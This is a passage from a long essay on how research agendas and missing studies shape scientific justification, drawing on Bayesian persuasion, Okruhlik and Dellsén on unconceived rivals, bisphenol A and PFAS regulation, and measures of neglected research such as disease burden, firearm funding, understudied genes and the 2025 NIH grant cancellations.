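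The investigation leaves the judge no worse off. Without it, she would have acquitted everyone and been right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent ones, the same total. Only the prosecutor benefits from the new information. A stricter judge would limit his gain. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, no investigation could persuade her to convict more than a third of defendants. Even a little evidence of her own would also help the original judge, because she convicts when the probability is exactly 0.5, and a small doubt is then enough to change her verdict.

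This is a mathematical result about ideal reasoners, and Kamenica and Gentzkow do not test it on real judges or regulators. Its main assumption is that the persuader cannot hide or alter the results. They think some real situations come close to this. American prosecutors must by law disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals will not consider a randomized trial unless its organizers registered it before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating with a perfectly rational judge could gain the prosecutor in their example more, so hiding results would not help him.

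Kamenica and Gentzkow also apply the model to a lobbying group that pays for a study to influence a well-meaning politician. The politician can set a policy at any level, so the group has no single threshold to aim for. In this example, the group does best with either a study that reveals the whole truth or no study at all, depending on how far its aims differ from hers. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience for such studies may not be fully rational, that sponsors may be able to distort the results afterwards, or that sponsors' aims may differ from those in the simple example.

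These explanations call for different remedies. If people mistake a selection of results for a fair sample, or if sponsors alter results, public registers of studies should help. Registers would not help the judge, who already knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and sees everything it finds. She would do better if someone other than the prosecutor chose some of the tests.

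## What missing research does to justification

The models of misleading evidence show that a skewed choice of studies can give people false beliefs. But a false belief can still be justified, so a defender of the value-free ideal has a reply. If every study is accurate and people reason correctly from the evidence they have, perhaps the choice of research questions changes only what people know, without affecting the link between evidence and conclusion.

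The argument against this defence is that a theory's support at a given time depends on the data people have and the rival theories they compare it with. Agenda choice helps determine which data exist and which rivals anyone has worked out, so it also helps determine how well supported a theory is. Since the ideal allows social and ethical values to guide agenda choice, those values affect the appraisal of theories even if every scientist obeys the ideal perfectly.

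Few people would deny that the choice of research questions affects the data. The claim about rivals needs more defence, as does the use of "supported", which can mean more than one thing.

### Rivals that nobody has proposed

Okruhlik (1994), in *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, thinks scientists can only compare theories that somebody has already stated and developed far enough to test. The comparison can show which of these theories is best, but not that the best one is true. Philosophers of science used to say that the origin of a hypothesis doesn't matter, because testing would filter out whatever prejudice or interest had inspired it. Okruhlik thinks this made sense when philosophers imagined scientists comparing each hypothesis directly with nature rather than with rival theories.

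She grants, for the sake of argument, that scientists make every such comparison perfectly. Suppose that men in a deeply sexist culture produce all the theories of female behaviour, and that every theory contains sexist assumptions. Testing will then select the best of these theories. That theory will look better after each round of tests, and the field may make real progress, but testing will not remove an assumption that all the candidates share.

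One of Okruhlik's examples is fertilization. The egg's surface grows small projections that clasp the sperm and draw it inwards, but biologists long described the egg as waiting passively while the sperm fought its way in. Photographs of sea urchin eggs showed the projections in 1895. Researchers largely ignored them until some biologists proposed theories that gave the egg an active part. Okruhlik says these theories are still controversial, but her point does not require them to be right.

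A detective can make the same mistake. If she suspects only the butler and the cook, she may dismiss the clay on the hall carpet as irrelevant. Once somebody mentions the gardener, the same clay becomes important evidence.

The available theories also affect which experiments people do. The primatologist C. R. Carpenter removed dominant males from a group of rhesus monkeys to test his idea about where social order came from. He did not remove other members for comparison, so the experiment couldn't show whether order depended on the dominant males or whether losing any member would have disturbed the group.

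Okruhlik's argument grew partly out of a dispute between the sociologist David Bloor and the philosopher Larry Laudan. Bloor argued that infinitely many theories could fit any set of data, so social factors must help decide which one scientists accept. Laudan replied that scientists are lucky to have even two credible theories, and can eventually find good scientific reasons to prefer one. Okruhlik thinks this reply doesn't address why scientists had those two theories in the first place and not others. Laudan admits that social factors influence which questions scientists ask and which theories they first propose, so he cannot be sure that testing removes that influence.

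The review *Biology and Society* objects that many of her examples involve extremely little evidence, and that people thought some of them speculative even at the time. Such cases may not be typical of science. This is a fair objection to a claim about science as a whole, but it matters less for neglected questions, where evidence is usually scarce too.

Okruhlik's account of testing is a bigger problem. If scientists could only rank the available theories, they could never say that one is probably true, but they do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, reported a probability of at least 90 per cent that human influence had contributed to changes in temperature extremes. Dellsén points out in *The Epistemic Impact of Theorizing* that anyone who thinks scientists can reach such conclusions has a reason to reject her argument.

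Dellsén therefore rebuilds the argument without her account of testing. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity reported no new experiments. Over the next decade, physicists became much more confident in his theory and less confident in older ones such as Lorentz's ether theory, although they had gained little new data relevant to the choice. They had learned that the old data had another good explanation, and Dellsén counts this as evidence in an extended sense. So if scientists' values lead them to develop rivals to only some theories, those theories will lose credibility, even if everyone reasons well.

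His examples come from less settled subjects than physics. The statistician R. A. Fisher smoked, disliked government regulation and took a fee from the tobacco industry. He suggested that lung cancer might cause smoking, because people might smoke more when they had an irritation they were not aware of. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd reviewed 21 evolutionary explanations of the female orgasm. All but one assumed that natural selection had favoured it, although the evidence did not favour these explanations over the idea that it was a by-product. Lloyd blames this partly on the assumption that female sexuality resembles male sexuality and partly on evolutionary biologists' general habit of looking for adaptations, so it is hard to tell how much of the imbalance came from social values.

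### Three theories and the same rats

Elliott and McKaughan (2009), in *How Values in Scientific Discovery and Pursuit Alter Theory Appraisal*, make a similar argument about research on pollution. They find that values can influence the appraisal of theories in three ways: through the choice of questions and projects, the design of experiments, and the creation and further investigation of theories.

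Their cases all concern low doses. *Hormesis* is the idea that a small amount of a toxic substance can be beneficial. *Endocrine disruption* is interference with hormones, which some chemicals may cause at very low doses. In *multiple chemical sensitivity*, people report becoming ill from exposures that most people tolerate. Widespread hormesis would support looser limits on pollution, while low-dose endocrine disruption would support tighter ones, so a lot of money depends on which of these ideas researchers investigate.

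An invented example shows how the argument works. A toxicologist has tested a chemical on rats at high doses and wants to know what it does at low ones. There are three theories:

- *Threshold:* the chemical is harmless below a certain dose.
- *Linear:* the harm shrinks in proportion to the dose, but never quite disappears.
- *Hormonal:* the chemical does ordinary harm at high doses and also does a different kind of harm at low ones, because it mimics a hormone.

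She begins by giving each of the three theories a probability of 1/3. All three predict equally strongly that the rats will become ill at high doses, so when the rats do become ill, Bayes's rule leaves each theory at 1/3. If nobody had thought of the hormonal theory, she would have started with the other two at 1/2 each and ended with them at 1/2. The evidence and the quality of her reasoning are the same in both cases, but the threshold theory ends at 1/2 instead of 1/3 when the hormonal theory is missing.

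Leaving out the hormonal theory also makes a useful experiment look pointless. At low doses, the threshold theory predicts no harm and the linear theory predicts so little that a small study would probably miss it. Nobody choosing between only these two would want to fund such a study. But suppose the study would report harm with probability 0.8 if the hormonal theory is true, and with probability 0.1 if either of the others is. If it did report harm, the probability of the hormonal theory would rise from 1/3 to 0.8, and that of each of the others would fall from 1/3 to 0.1.

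A careful toxicologist would suspect that nobody had thought of every theory, so she wouldn't put the two known ones at 1/2 each. She would keep some probability for "something else", which philosophers call the *catch-all hypothesis*. If she keeps 10 per cent, the threshold and linear theories get 45 per cent each. Then a colleague proposes the hormonal theory. If she finds it as plausible as the other two, she might give each of the three 30 per cent and leave 10 per cent for something else. The old theories would then have lost a third of their probability without any new data. She could have avoided this by setting aside 40 per cent at the start, but the high-dose results gave her no reason to. Bayes's rule does not specify how to divide up the probabilities when a new theory appears, and Dellsén leaves that question to other philosophers.

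Elliott and McKaughan say that a new theory can "transform what appeared to be irrelevant facts into crucial pieces of evidence". Dellsén, who quotes this, reads them as denying that the new theory changes the evidential relation between the existing theories and the data, and he thinks this concedes too much.

Each side is right about one meaning of "support". The new hormonal theory doesn't change how well the threshold theory predicts the high-dose results, and the threshold theory is still exactly as likely as the linear theory. If support means a comparison between those two theories, it hasn't changed. But the probability that the threshold theory is true has fallen. A regulator deciding whether a low dose is safe needs to know that probability, and knowing only that the threshold theory is as likely as the linear one doesn't help much.

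### Bisphenol A at low doses

The dispute over bisphenol A, the plastics chemical that industry tested on insensitive rats, has the same structure. According to *The Toxic Origins of Disease*, the EPA estimates a safe human exposure from animal studies. It takes the lowest dose that did harm, or the highest that did none, and divides by a safety factor. For bisphenol A, the lowest harmful dose was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and the EPA divided that by 1,000 to set its reference dose. The method assumes that a smaller dose does less harm. Hormones can behave differently, because they stimulate their receptors at low concentrations but can inhibit the same pathways at high ones, when the receptors are saturated.

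Vom Saal, the critic of the industry's studies, also complained in *Are EDCs Blurring Issues of Gender?* that official testing starts from the highest dose the animals can tolerate and rarely goes more than fiftyfold below it. Other researchers were reporting effects at doses millions of times lower.

By 2005 there were many low-dose studies. More than 90 per cent of the government-funded ones had reported significant effects, and none of the industry-funded ones had.

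Those figures do not show who was right. The industry's choice of rats explains some of the difference and is a clear example of values shaping evidence through experimental design. But university scientists may find it easier to publish an effect than the lack of one. A fair comparison would use studies with similar animals, doses and measurements but different funders.

The evidence also depended on which studies a reviewer included. The review sponsored by the American Plastics Council had called the evidence for low-dose effects very weak. Vom Saal and Hughes (2006), in *Bisphenol A*, answer that it covered only 19 of the many studies available, and that a comprehensive review leads to the opposite conclusion. A reader who saw only those 19 studies might have been justified in finding the evidence weak.

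Regulators then had to decide which research to trust. Myers and colleagues (2009), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, say that the agencies that declared bisphenol A safe relied mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice, a set of official rules for running and recording experiments. An expert panel sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health had drawn on about 700 articles and reached a very different view of the risks. Tyl (2009), who had directed some of the criticized studies, objected in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* that Myers and colleagues had not discussed the different roles of exploratory research and studies that follow official testing guidelines.

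Tyl has a point, because exploratory studies are often small and a regulator needs results that other laboratories can repeat. But the requirements can also favour better-funded researchers. *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health*, a later review of research on egg cells, looked at eight animal studies that the Food and Drug Administration had assessed between 2009 and 2013. All eight reported harm, and the agency dismissed seven for reasons that included unclear methods, fewer than three doses and fewer than ten replicates. These standards are sensible, but a laboratory with a small grant may not be able to afford three doses and enough animals. Funders therefore have some influence over whose results a regulator will count, even if the regulator applies the standards fairly.

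Retha Newbold, another researcher quoted alongside vom Saal, was more cautious. She was sure that low doses of hormone-disrupting chemicals had effects, but she said nobody yet knew whether those effects were harmful. She said finding out would require studies designed for the purpose, including more research on people.

### When silence is evidence

"There is no evidence that this chemical is harmful" can mean that people looked hard and found nothing, or that nobody looked. Readers can easily mistake one for the other.

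Suppose that 30 of 100 chemicals are harmful, and that a test detects harmful chemicals nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. If researchers test every chemical and report all the harm they find, the chemicals with no reported harm are the 70 harmless ones and the 3 harmful ones that the test missed. The chance that a chemical with no reported harm is harmful is then 3 in 73, or 4 per cent. But if each chemical has only a 10 per cent chance of being tested, the tests detect fewer than 3 of the harmful chemicals on average, and about 27 remain unreported. The chance that a chemical with no reported harm is harmful is then 28 per cent, hardly lower than the original 30.

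A bad test is almost as uninformative as no test. If someone tested every chemical, but on animals so insensitive that the test detected harm only one time in ten, the answer would again be 28 per cent. It would be the same if the test were good but its owner published only one in ten findings of harm. The answer depends on the chance that someone ran the test, found the harm and told people. If any one of these steps is unlikely, silence is very weak evidence that a chemical is safe.

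A lack of published results is sometimes even evidence of harm. Suppose there is an even chance that a company has tested any given chemical, and suppose it publishes every reassuring result but no worrying ones. Half of the harmless chemicals will then have a published clean result. Nearly all of the harmful ones will have no published result, because the company either did not test them or hid what it found. A chemical with no published result has a 45 per cent chance of being harmful.

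This helps to explain how Americans remained ignorant of the dangers of PFAS, a class of about 5,000 industrial chemicals that do not break down naturally in the environment and are used in products such as non-stick pans, fabric protectors and firefighting foam. *Producing Ignorance Through Regulatory Structure* (Richter, Cordner and Brown, 2020) begins its account in the 1960s, when DuPont started studying the toxicity of PFOA, the compound it used to make Teflon. By 1976 another manufacturer, 3M, had found fluorine compounds of this general kind in its workers' blood. Regulators and academic scientists did not become widely aware of the problem until the late 1990s and early 2000s.

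They learned of it largely through a farming family. The Tennants lost their entire herd of cattle after DuPont began dumping waste containing PFOA next to their farm, and sued in 1999. Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained a large amount of the company's toxicity data, and in 2001 he organized a class action for about 80,000 residents. DuPont settled and agreed to pay up to $70 million for a study of the residents' health. The study linked PFOA to kidney and testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. By then PFAS were almost everywhere, and national testing found them in the blood of more than 98 per cent of the people sampled.

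Richter, Cordner and Brown (2018) introduced the term *unseen science* for research that an institution carries out and does not share, which describes this case better than *undone science* does. To an outsider in 1990, the two looked the same, because neither produced anything to read. In terms of the example, the chance that someone had run a test was very high, but the chance that they would publish a worrying result was low. Anyone who knew that DuPont was studying PFOA and took the lack of bad news as reassurance would therefore have made a serious mistake.

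Richter and colleagues trace much of this to the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which relies on companies to research the risks of their own products. They interviewed people involved with PFAS and searched archives, and Richter spent seven months observing two EPA offices and people dealing with contamination in Minnesota. They conclude that the law let manufacturers decide what to find out and what to share, while regulators worked with selective ignorance and residents often had no idea that there was anything to ask about. Ohayon (2024), in *Persistent chemicals persistent activism*, adds that American rules favour confidential business information, and that most campaigning about PFAS began after 2016. One class of chemicals cannot show how often the law has this effect, but the case is serious because the law was supposed to control toxic substances.

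More testing did not fully solve the problem. *The Devil they Knew* describes a national programme that checked drinking water for only a few of the thousands of PFAS and ended in 2015. The programme required reports only from water systems serving more than 10,000 people, and only when levels passed a threshold. A resident of a small town therefore could not tell from the lack of a report whether her water contained PFAS.

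### Evidence that someone should have had

The calculation about silence works only for people who know roughly how likely the tests were. Someone who reasonably but wrongly thinks that officials check every chemical will arrive at 4 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether her confidence is justified.

On one view, justification depends only on the evidence a person has, so a gap she couldn't have known about does not count against her. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that evidence a person lacks can also undermine her justification, if other people are entitled to expect her to have it. A doctor who has not read a medical journal for years may reason perfectly from what she remembers. But if recent trials have shown that her usual treatment is dangerous, most people would hesitate to say she is justified in believing it safe.

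This fits some of the people in the PFAS case. A DuPont spokesman who declared PFOA safe without reading his own company's studies would be like the doctor, but a resident drinking the water would not, since nobody could expect her to have seen those studies. The EPA is harder to judge. People expect a regulator to know about dangerous chemicals, but Richter and colleagues say the law limited what the agency could find out. It seems fairer to blame Congress for that than to call each official's belief unjustified.

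Goldberg's idea is harder to apply to research that was never done. The evidence the doctor is missing exists, and one can check that it goes against her belief. If nobody did a study, nobody knows what it would have shown, so nobody can say that its results would have undermined a particular belief. One can say only that people should not have treated the gap as a finding. This criticism requires no theory of duty for those who know about the gap, because the 28 per cent already reflects the gap.

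If Goldberg is right, though, defenders of the value-free ideal have another difficulty. Whether someone is entitled to expect a company or agency to gather certain evidence depends partly on what is at stake and who might be hurt. Social and ethical judgments would then help determine whether a belief is justified, not just which beliefs people form.

### Hedging and waiting

Defenders of the ideal have developed their replies mostly in the debate about how much evidence is enough. According to Elliott, one reply is that scientists can report the evidence and leave policy makers to judge whether it is enough. Another, which Gregor Betz has proposed, is that scientists can hedge their claims until there is practically no risk of error.

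Hedging works fairly well against the argument from missing research. The toxicologist could report that the threshold and linear theories fit the high-dose results equally well, and this would remain true after someone proposed the hormonal theory. Richard Jeffrey's older proposal that scientists should simply assign probabilities lacks this advantage, because the probabilities depend on which rival theories someone has thought of.

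Elliott points out that heavily hedged claims are not much use to policy makers. A regulator has to set a limit for low doses, and the toxicologist's hedged statement does not cover them. It helps if she adds that nobody has tested low doses, but she can mention only the gaps she recognizes. In the case of PFAS, most scientists outside the companies did not know there was a gap.

Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown have argued that research involves too many choices for scientists to defer them all to policy makers. The choice of what to study makes this problem worse because it is made early. By the time a policy maker sees the evidence on bisphenol A, other people have chosen which rats and doses to use, perhaps years earlier. She can decide how much evidence is enough, but she can't base her decision on experiments that were never done.

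Scientists could also withhold judgment until someone fills the gap. Justin Biddle answers that this is impractical because scientists so often face questions that the available evidence cannot settle. A scientist can honestly say she doesn't know whether a chemical is harmful, but the law then determines who bears the risk. The chemical stays on sale under rules that require proof of harm, whereas precautionary rules would keep it off the market.

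More recent defenders of value freedom ask for less. Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga argue that it is worth pursuing, and Elliott counts them among the philosophers who let values influence science but try to minimize the influence. This version of the ideal is much harder to refute, and it gives its supporters a reason to care about agenda choice. If they want accepted theories to reflect social values as little as possible, they have to worry about rivals that nobody developed and tests that nobody ran, because values can influence which theories are accepted through these gaps. They cannot remove values from agenda choice, because people need some reason to study one thing instead of another. But they could encourage researchers with different values to study the same problem, as Okruhlik and Dellsén also recommend. Elliott thinks proposals like these are better described as ways of managing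 values than as defences of value freedom, but this disagreement is largely about terminology.

A gap in research does not by itself make a conclusion unsound. Every inquiry is incomplete, whether because of values, cost or bad luck, and nobody thinks that a lack of telescopes made early astronomy unjustified. But gaps that follow from someone's interests, unlike those due to bad luck, tend to bias the evidence in one direction. If companies avoid low-dose studies because they fear the results, the missing studies are more likely than average to be unfavourable. A scientist who knows this should not treat the published studies as a fair sample, however good each one is.

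### What the defenders can keep

Hicks (2014), in *A New Direction for Science and Values*, defines the defenders' position more narrowly than most of its critics do. He calls it *isolationism*, the view that ethical and political values may not legitimately influence the standards by which scientists accept or reject hypotheses. An isolationist can admit that values affect whether a community uses good standards, as long as values don't affect what those standards require.

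The argument from missing research doesn't refute isolationism, since Okruhlik assumes perfect standards and the toxicologist follows every rule. The source of funding for the data doesn't affect how two stated theories compare on them, so it would be a mistake to reject an accurate study of stress because a tobacco company funded it.

This doesn't justify the comfort defenders have drawn from it. Carl Hempel, whom Dellsén quotes, held that scientific objectivity is safe because people may invent theories freely but can accept them only after critical scrutiny. But scrutiny can't make up for a rival theory that nobody invented or an experiment that nobody did. Values can therefore affect which theories scientists accept, and how confident they should be in them, without changing the standards for accepting them. Defenders also can't treat a lack of reported problems with a product as a reason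 for confidence unless they can show that someone looked for problems and would have reported them.

A research agenda can even shape the standards for what counts as evidence. For a long time, many anthropologists believed that men's hunting had driven human evolution, and they took stone tools as evidence. Hicks, following Londa Schiebinger, describes how archaeology steered women away from outdoor and managerial work and towards studying the simpler flake tools found on the floors of houses. Men in the field defined the interesting tools as weapons. Archaeologists then treated weapons as the most important evidence about early societies, which favoured the hunting theory.

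The rival theory gave women's gathering a much larger part. Okruhlik mentions estimates that gathering supplied up to 80 per cent of the diet in some societies. Patty Jo Watson and Mary Kennedy made a related criticism of theories about the origin of farming. These theories said that women gathered plants before farming began and tended crops afterwards, but credited men with inventing it. Hicks thinks these archaeologists were challenging the field's standards of evidence, and that their feminist values legitimately helped them do it.

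An isolationist could answer that ranking weapons above other tools was simply a bad standard, and that one needn't be a feminist to say so. That may well be true, but the men who specialized in weapons had little reason to notice the mistake, and those who studied the other tools had little say in which evidence mattered.

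## Measuring what is left unstudied

To call a question neglected is to claim that it gets less research than it should, which requires some idea of how much it should get. A list of missing studies can't provide that, because there are endless questions nobody has asked. Researchers have instead compared the amount of research on a topic with the harm it involves, its scientific promise, what scientists study when no company funds them, and what different groups of scientists choose to study. These baselines measure different things, so a topic can look neglected by one but not by another.

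### Harm

Health researchers often measure harm in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. As *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases by Comparing National Institutes of Health Funding* explains, this measure adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poorer health, weighted by the severity of the illness. Under the simplest baseline, a disease that causes a tenth of DALYs worldwide should get a tenth of the world's medical research.

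Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public funding withdrawal*, applied this baseline to 8.6 million papers published between 1999 and 2021. They used a large language model to match the papers to 16 disease groups and checked the matches against doctors' judgments. Cancers, neurological disorders and digestive diseases accounted for a larger share of the research than of the disease burden. Heart disease, respiratory infections, and disorders of mothers and newborns accounted for a smaller share of the research than of the burden. The diseases studied most relative to their burden were mainly those of North America, Europe and Oceania, where scientists do more research relative to the local disease burden.

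The team summarized the mismatch in one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. The usual formula multiplies each disease's share of the harm by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the disease's share of research, then adds up the results. If there are only two diseases, which do equal harm, and 80 per cent of research is on the first, the divergence is 0.22. If better sanitation then shrinks the second disease until it does only 30 per cent of the harm, the divergence falls to 0.03, even though the division of research has not changed.

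Something similar happened in the real data. The divergence fell by about half between 1999 and 2019, mainly because infectious diseases and other conditions of poverty became less common. The distribution of research barely moved. When Schmallenbach and colleagues held each disease's share of research at its 1999 level and let only the harm change, the decline was almost the same. When they held the harm constant and let the research change, the decline disappeared.

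They also looked for a delayed response, since a new research programme takes years to produce papers, but found none within ten years. Basic and clinical research followed the same pattern. Sub-Saharan Africa was the only world region to put a growing share of its research into the infectious, maternal and nutritional conditions it suffers from most.

This baseline assumes that research should be proportional to harm, which Schmallenbach and colleagues call a normative principle. It also measures only the harm that remains after existing treatment. If a vaccine has nearly eliminated a disease, the disease causes few DALYs, and research to keep the vaccine effective will look excessive. Counting papers gives a small case report the same weight as a large trial. And a disease's share of research can fall even as the amount of research on it grows.

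### Gun violence

*Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* ranks the behaviours and exposures behind American deaths, such as tobacco, poor diet and firearms, by how many people they kill and by how much federal research funding they receive. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.16, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Research on sexual behaviour received $5.4 billion a year on average, while research on tobacco, the second leading cause of death, received less than a tenth of that. Firearms killed about 40,000 people in 2017, and research on them received about $900,000 a year, or roughly $22 per death.

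These figures depend heavily on how the researchers sorted the grants. Research on sexual behaviour presumably includes a lot of HIV work, which has large benefits outside the United States. The search found no firearms grants from 2010 to 2014, and different search terms might have found a few. But no reasonable change of categories would close a gap this large.

The ranking also depends on the measure of harm. *Do black lives matter in public health research and training?* uses potential years of life lost, which gives more weight to the deaths of young people. It compares the years lost to 31 causes of death in 2014 with the number of articles and major National Institutes of Health grants on each cause in 2015. It calls for more funding for research on homicide and firearms. Homicide disproportionately affects Black Americans, so a shortage of research on it does too. Harm can also be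 measured in money. According to *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, gun injuries cost more than $45 billion a year in medical care and lost work.

The gap in firearm research, unlike most gaps in the study of world disease, has a known political history. In 1996 Congress forbade the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to spend injury-prevention money on promoting gun control. The wording did not prohibit research, but the agency largely stopped paying for it. In *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, the emergency physicians Betz, Ranney and Wintemute (2016) described the result as a 19-year-old prohibition on CDC funding for research on firearm injury, and complained that Congress had just failed to reverse it.

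Congress resumed funding research on firearm injury prevention in the 2020 budget. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* covers fiscal years 2020 to 2022, when the NIH spent about $33.5 million a year on this research and the CDC about $16.3 million. (These sums use the units in the article's table. Its text gives a total of only $536,600 for all agencies, which must be an error.) Federal grants contributed to about 65 publications a year.

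The source of funding still affected which questions researchers studied. Health agencies were more likely to fund studies of suicide and accidental shootings, while the National Institute of Justice and the National Science Foundation were more likely to fund studies of mass shootings. A count of all gun research would miss this difference. A topic can be well funded overall while particular questions within it remain neglected.

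### Scientific promise

A question can also count as neglected if experiments have pointed to it and nobody has followed up. Genetics is a convenient field for testing this, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes and researchers can count the papers on each one.

*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined 909 studies that each tested a very large number of genes at once. The studies used four methods. CRISPR screens disable genes and record what changes. Transcriptomics measures which genes become more or less active. Affinity purification finds which proteins bind to one another, and genome-wide association studies look for genetic variants that are more common in people with a given trait. Richardson and colleagues called a gene a "hit" if a study found a statistically significant result for it, then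 checked whether the paper's title or abstract mentioned the gene.

| Method | Studies | Different genes that were hits | Hits named in a title or abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR screens | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) |
| Transcriptomics | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) |
| Affinity purification | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) |
| Genome-wide association | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) |

The low percentages are not surprising, because an abstract can name only a few genes. The important result is that, with the first three methods, scientists mostly named genes that already had many papers, even though the hits included plenty of little-studied ones. Later papers that cited these studies largely repeated the choice. Scientists therefore dropped the little-studied genes at some point between getting the results and publishing them.

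Since 2001, papers on less popular genes have tended to get more citations than papers on popular ones, so fear of being ignored would not justify avoiding them. For large-scale experiments, the choice of gene made no clear difference to citations. Richardson and colleagues tested 45 other possible influences and found that 33 were associated with which hits scientists named. One of the best predictors was whether a standard catalogue sold a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in experiments) for the gene. Laboratories make such materials for the genes they already study, which makes those genes easier for other laboratories to study.

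But being a hit is weak evidence that a gene is promising. Nearly every protein-coding gene was a hit in at least one of the 148 transcriptomics studies, and they can't all be important. Alzheimer's disease provides a stricter test, because an NIH initiative selected genes as promising targets for treatment. Richardson and colleagues report that 44 per cent of these genes had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease.

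An earlier paper from the same group, *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018), examined how attention is distributed across all human genes. A model using only 430 chemical, physical and biological properties of genes, such as length and activity in different tissues, predicted quite well how many papers each gene had. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show genetic signs of importance, but they received about thirteen times as much attention.

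Research also stayed concentrated on genes that scientists had studied early. The 16 per cent of genes they had written about by 1991 accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. NIH funding followed the same pattern. A model based on the genes' properties and on when scientists first studied similar genes in animals predicted funding with a correlation of 0.70. Adding all the database information on the genes' links to disease raised the correlation only to 0.73, and a model using the disease links alone reached 0.43. Even NIH grants meant for exploratory research went largely to familiar genes.

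### The sponsor's interest

Studies of industry influence compare the topics a company funds with the topics that matter to the public, or with what scientists study without its money. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that Fabbri and colleagues examined research projects sponsored by the food industry and found that 40 per cent concerned a lack of physical activity and 10 per cent concerned highly processed food. This pattern is consistent with industrial distraction, but independent researchers also study exercise, so the percentages are weak evidence of it until someone compares them with obesity research that the industry did not fund.

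Drug trials give a clearer result. The same article cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Doctors and patients usually want to know which of two competing drugs works better, but a company has little reason to test its product against a rival's, because the rival's may work better. Here the missing question is specific, and one can find it by reading the trial designs.

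It is harder to tell whether industry money has changed whole fields. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of alcohol industry funding, cites Fabbri and colleagues for the view that such money can move fields towards topics that serve commercial interests. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* describes the evidence on universities as mixed and points out two weaknesses. Many studies rely on scientists' own reports of whether industry has influenced their choice of topic, and scientists may not notice that it has. Others count only direct sponsorship and miss scientists who take no company money but follow an agenda that companies helped to set.

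Schmallenbach and colleagues compared papers with and without industry involvement and found almost no difference in how research responded to changes in harm, except in late-stage trials of new drugs, where industry-linked research matched the burden of disease less well. However, their data missed some industry funding, and if companies also influence independent scientists, the comparison will understate industry's effect.

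When an industry is new, researchers can study a field before the industry's influence has spread. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* reports that Canada legalized cannabis in October 2018 and that two universities announced professorships funded by cannabis companies the next month. The topics included the drug's medical potential, the genetics of growing it in a cold climate and its possible role in the opioid crisis. A researcher could compare what these departments studied before and after the money arrived, and do the same for departments that received none.

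### Who does the research

Researchers may choose topics partly because of their own lives, just as the daughters of women who took DES campaigned for research on its harms. If groups of scientists prefer different topics, a profession that excludes one group will probably produce less research on that group's topics. Measuring this requires data on both the researchers and the topics they study. Even good data would leave it unclear whether researchers preferred their topics or were steered toward them. The women archaeologists who studied flake tools, for example, did so partly because the field had steered them there.

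Higher Ed Dive's *NIH grant terminations disproportionately hurt women, early-career researchers* reports an analysis of 2,291 grants that the US National Institutes of Health cancelled between February and mid-August 2025. Women led 46.1 per cent of them. Their grants averaged $940,000, against $1.4 million for men, and a larger share of the money was still unspent. Women and early-career scientists were also more likely to depend on a single grant, so the cancellations probably drove more of them out of research. The analysis does not compare the topics that women and men studied, so it can't show how much the research agenda changed as a result.

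The NIH cancelled some grants because of who the researchers were. These grants were meant to bring people from underrepresented groups into science, and the NIH counted people with disabilities and people from poor rural areas among those groups. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *The duo tracking deep cuts to U.S. health research point out stories*, holders of these grants could study any topic. Cancelling the grants therefore ended research on subjects that nobody had objected to.

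### The American grant cancellations

Most gaps in research can't be traced to a dated decision by an identifiable person, so historians have to reconstruct how they arose. The grant cancellations that began in early 2025 are an exception. The NIH had almost never withdrawn a grant before then. ProPublica reports that, out of tens of thousands of grants, it had ended fewer than five since 2012 for breaking their terms. In January 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and against "gender ideology", and agencies began looking for grants that conflicted with them.

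Federal officials chose which grants to cancel largely by keyword. Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts* reports that the NIH and the NSF confirmed in court documents that they had searched for terms such as "diversity" and "health equity". At the National Endowment for the Humanities, officials from the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office, relied on ChatGPT to choose grants to cancel, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End 'DEI' Grants*. ACLU's *Complaint* (2026), from researchers' lawsuit against the NIH, alleges that the agency also targeted work on the health effects of climate change, vaccine hesitancy and the harm done by inaccurate information.

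Estimates of the number of affected grants vary because people count different things. The 2,291 cancelled NIH grants in the analysis of women and early-career researchers were worth nearly $5.1 billion, with just under $2.5 billion unspent. The NIH froze another 1,534. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* counts more than 3,800 grants that the two agencies cancelled or froze, with about $3 billion unspent. Grant Witness, a project that tracks the cuts, has the highest count, at 5,484 affected NIH grants, including 3,372 that the agency later reinstated.

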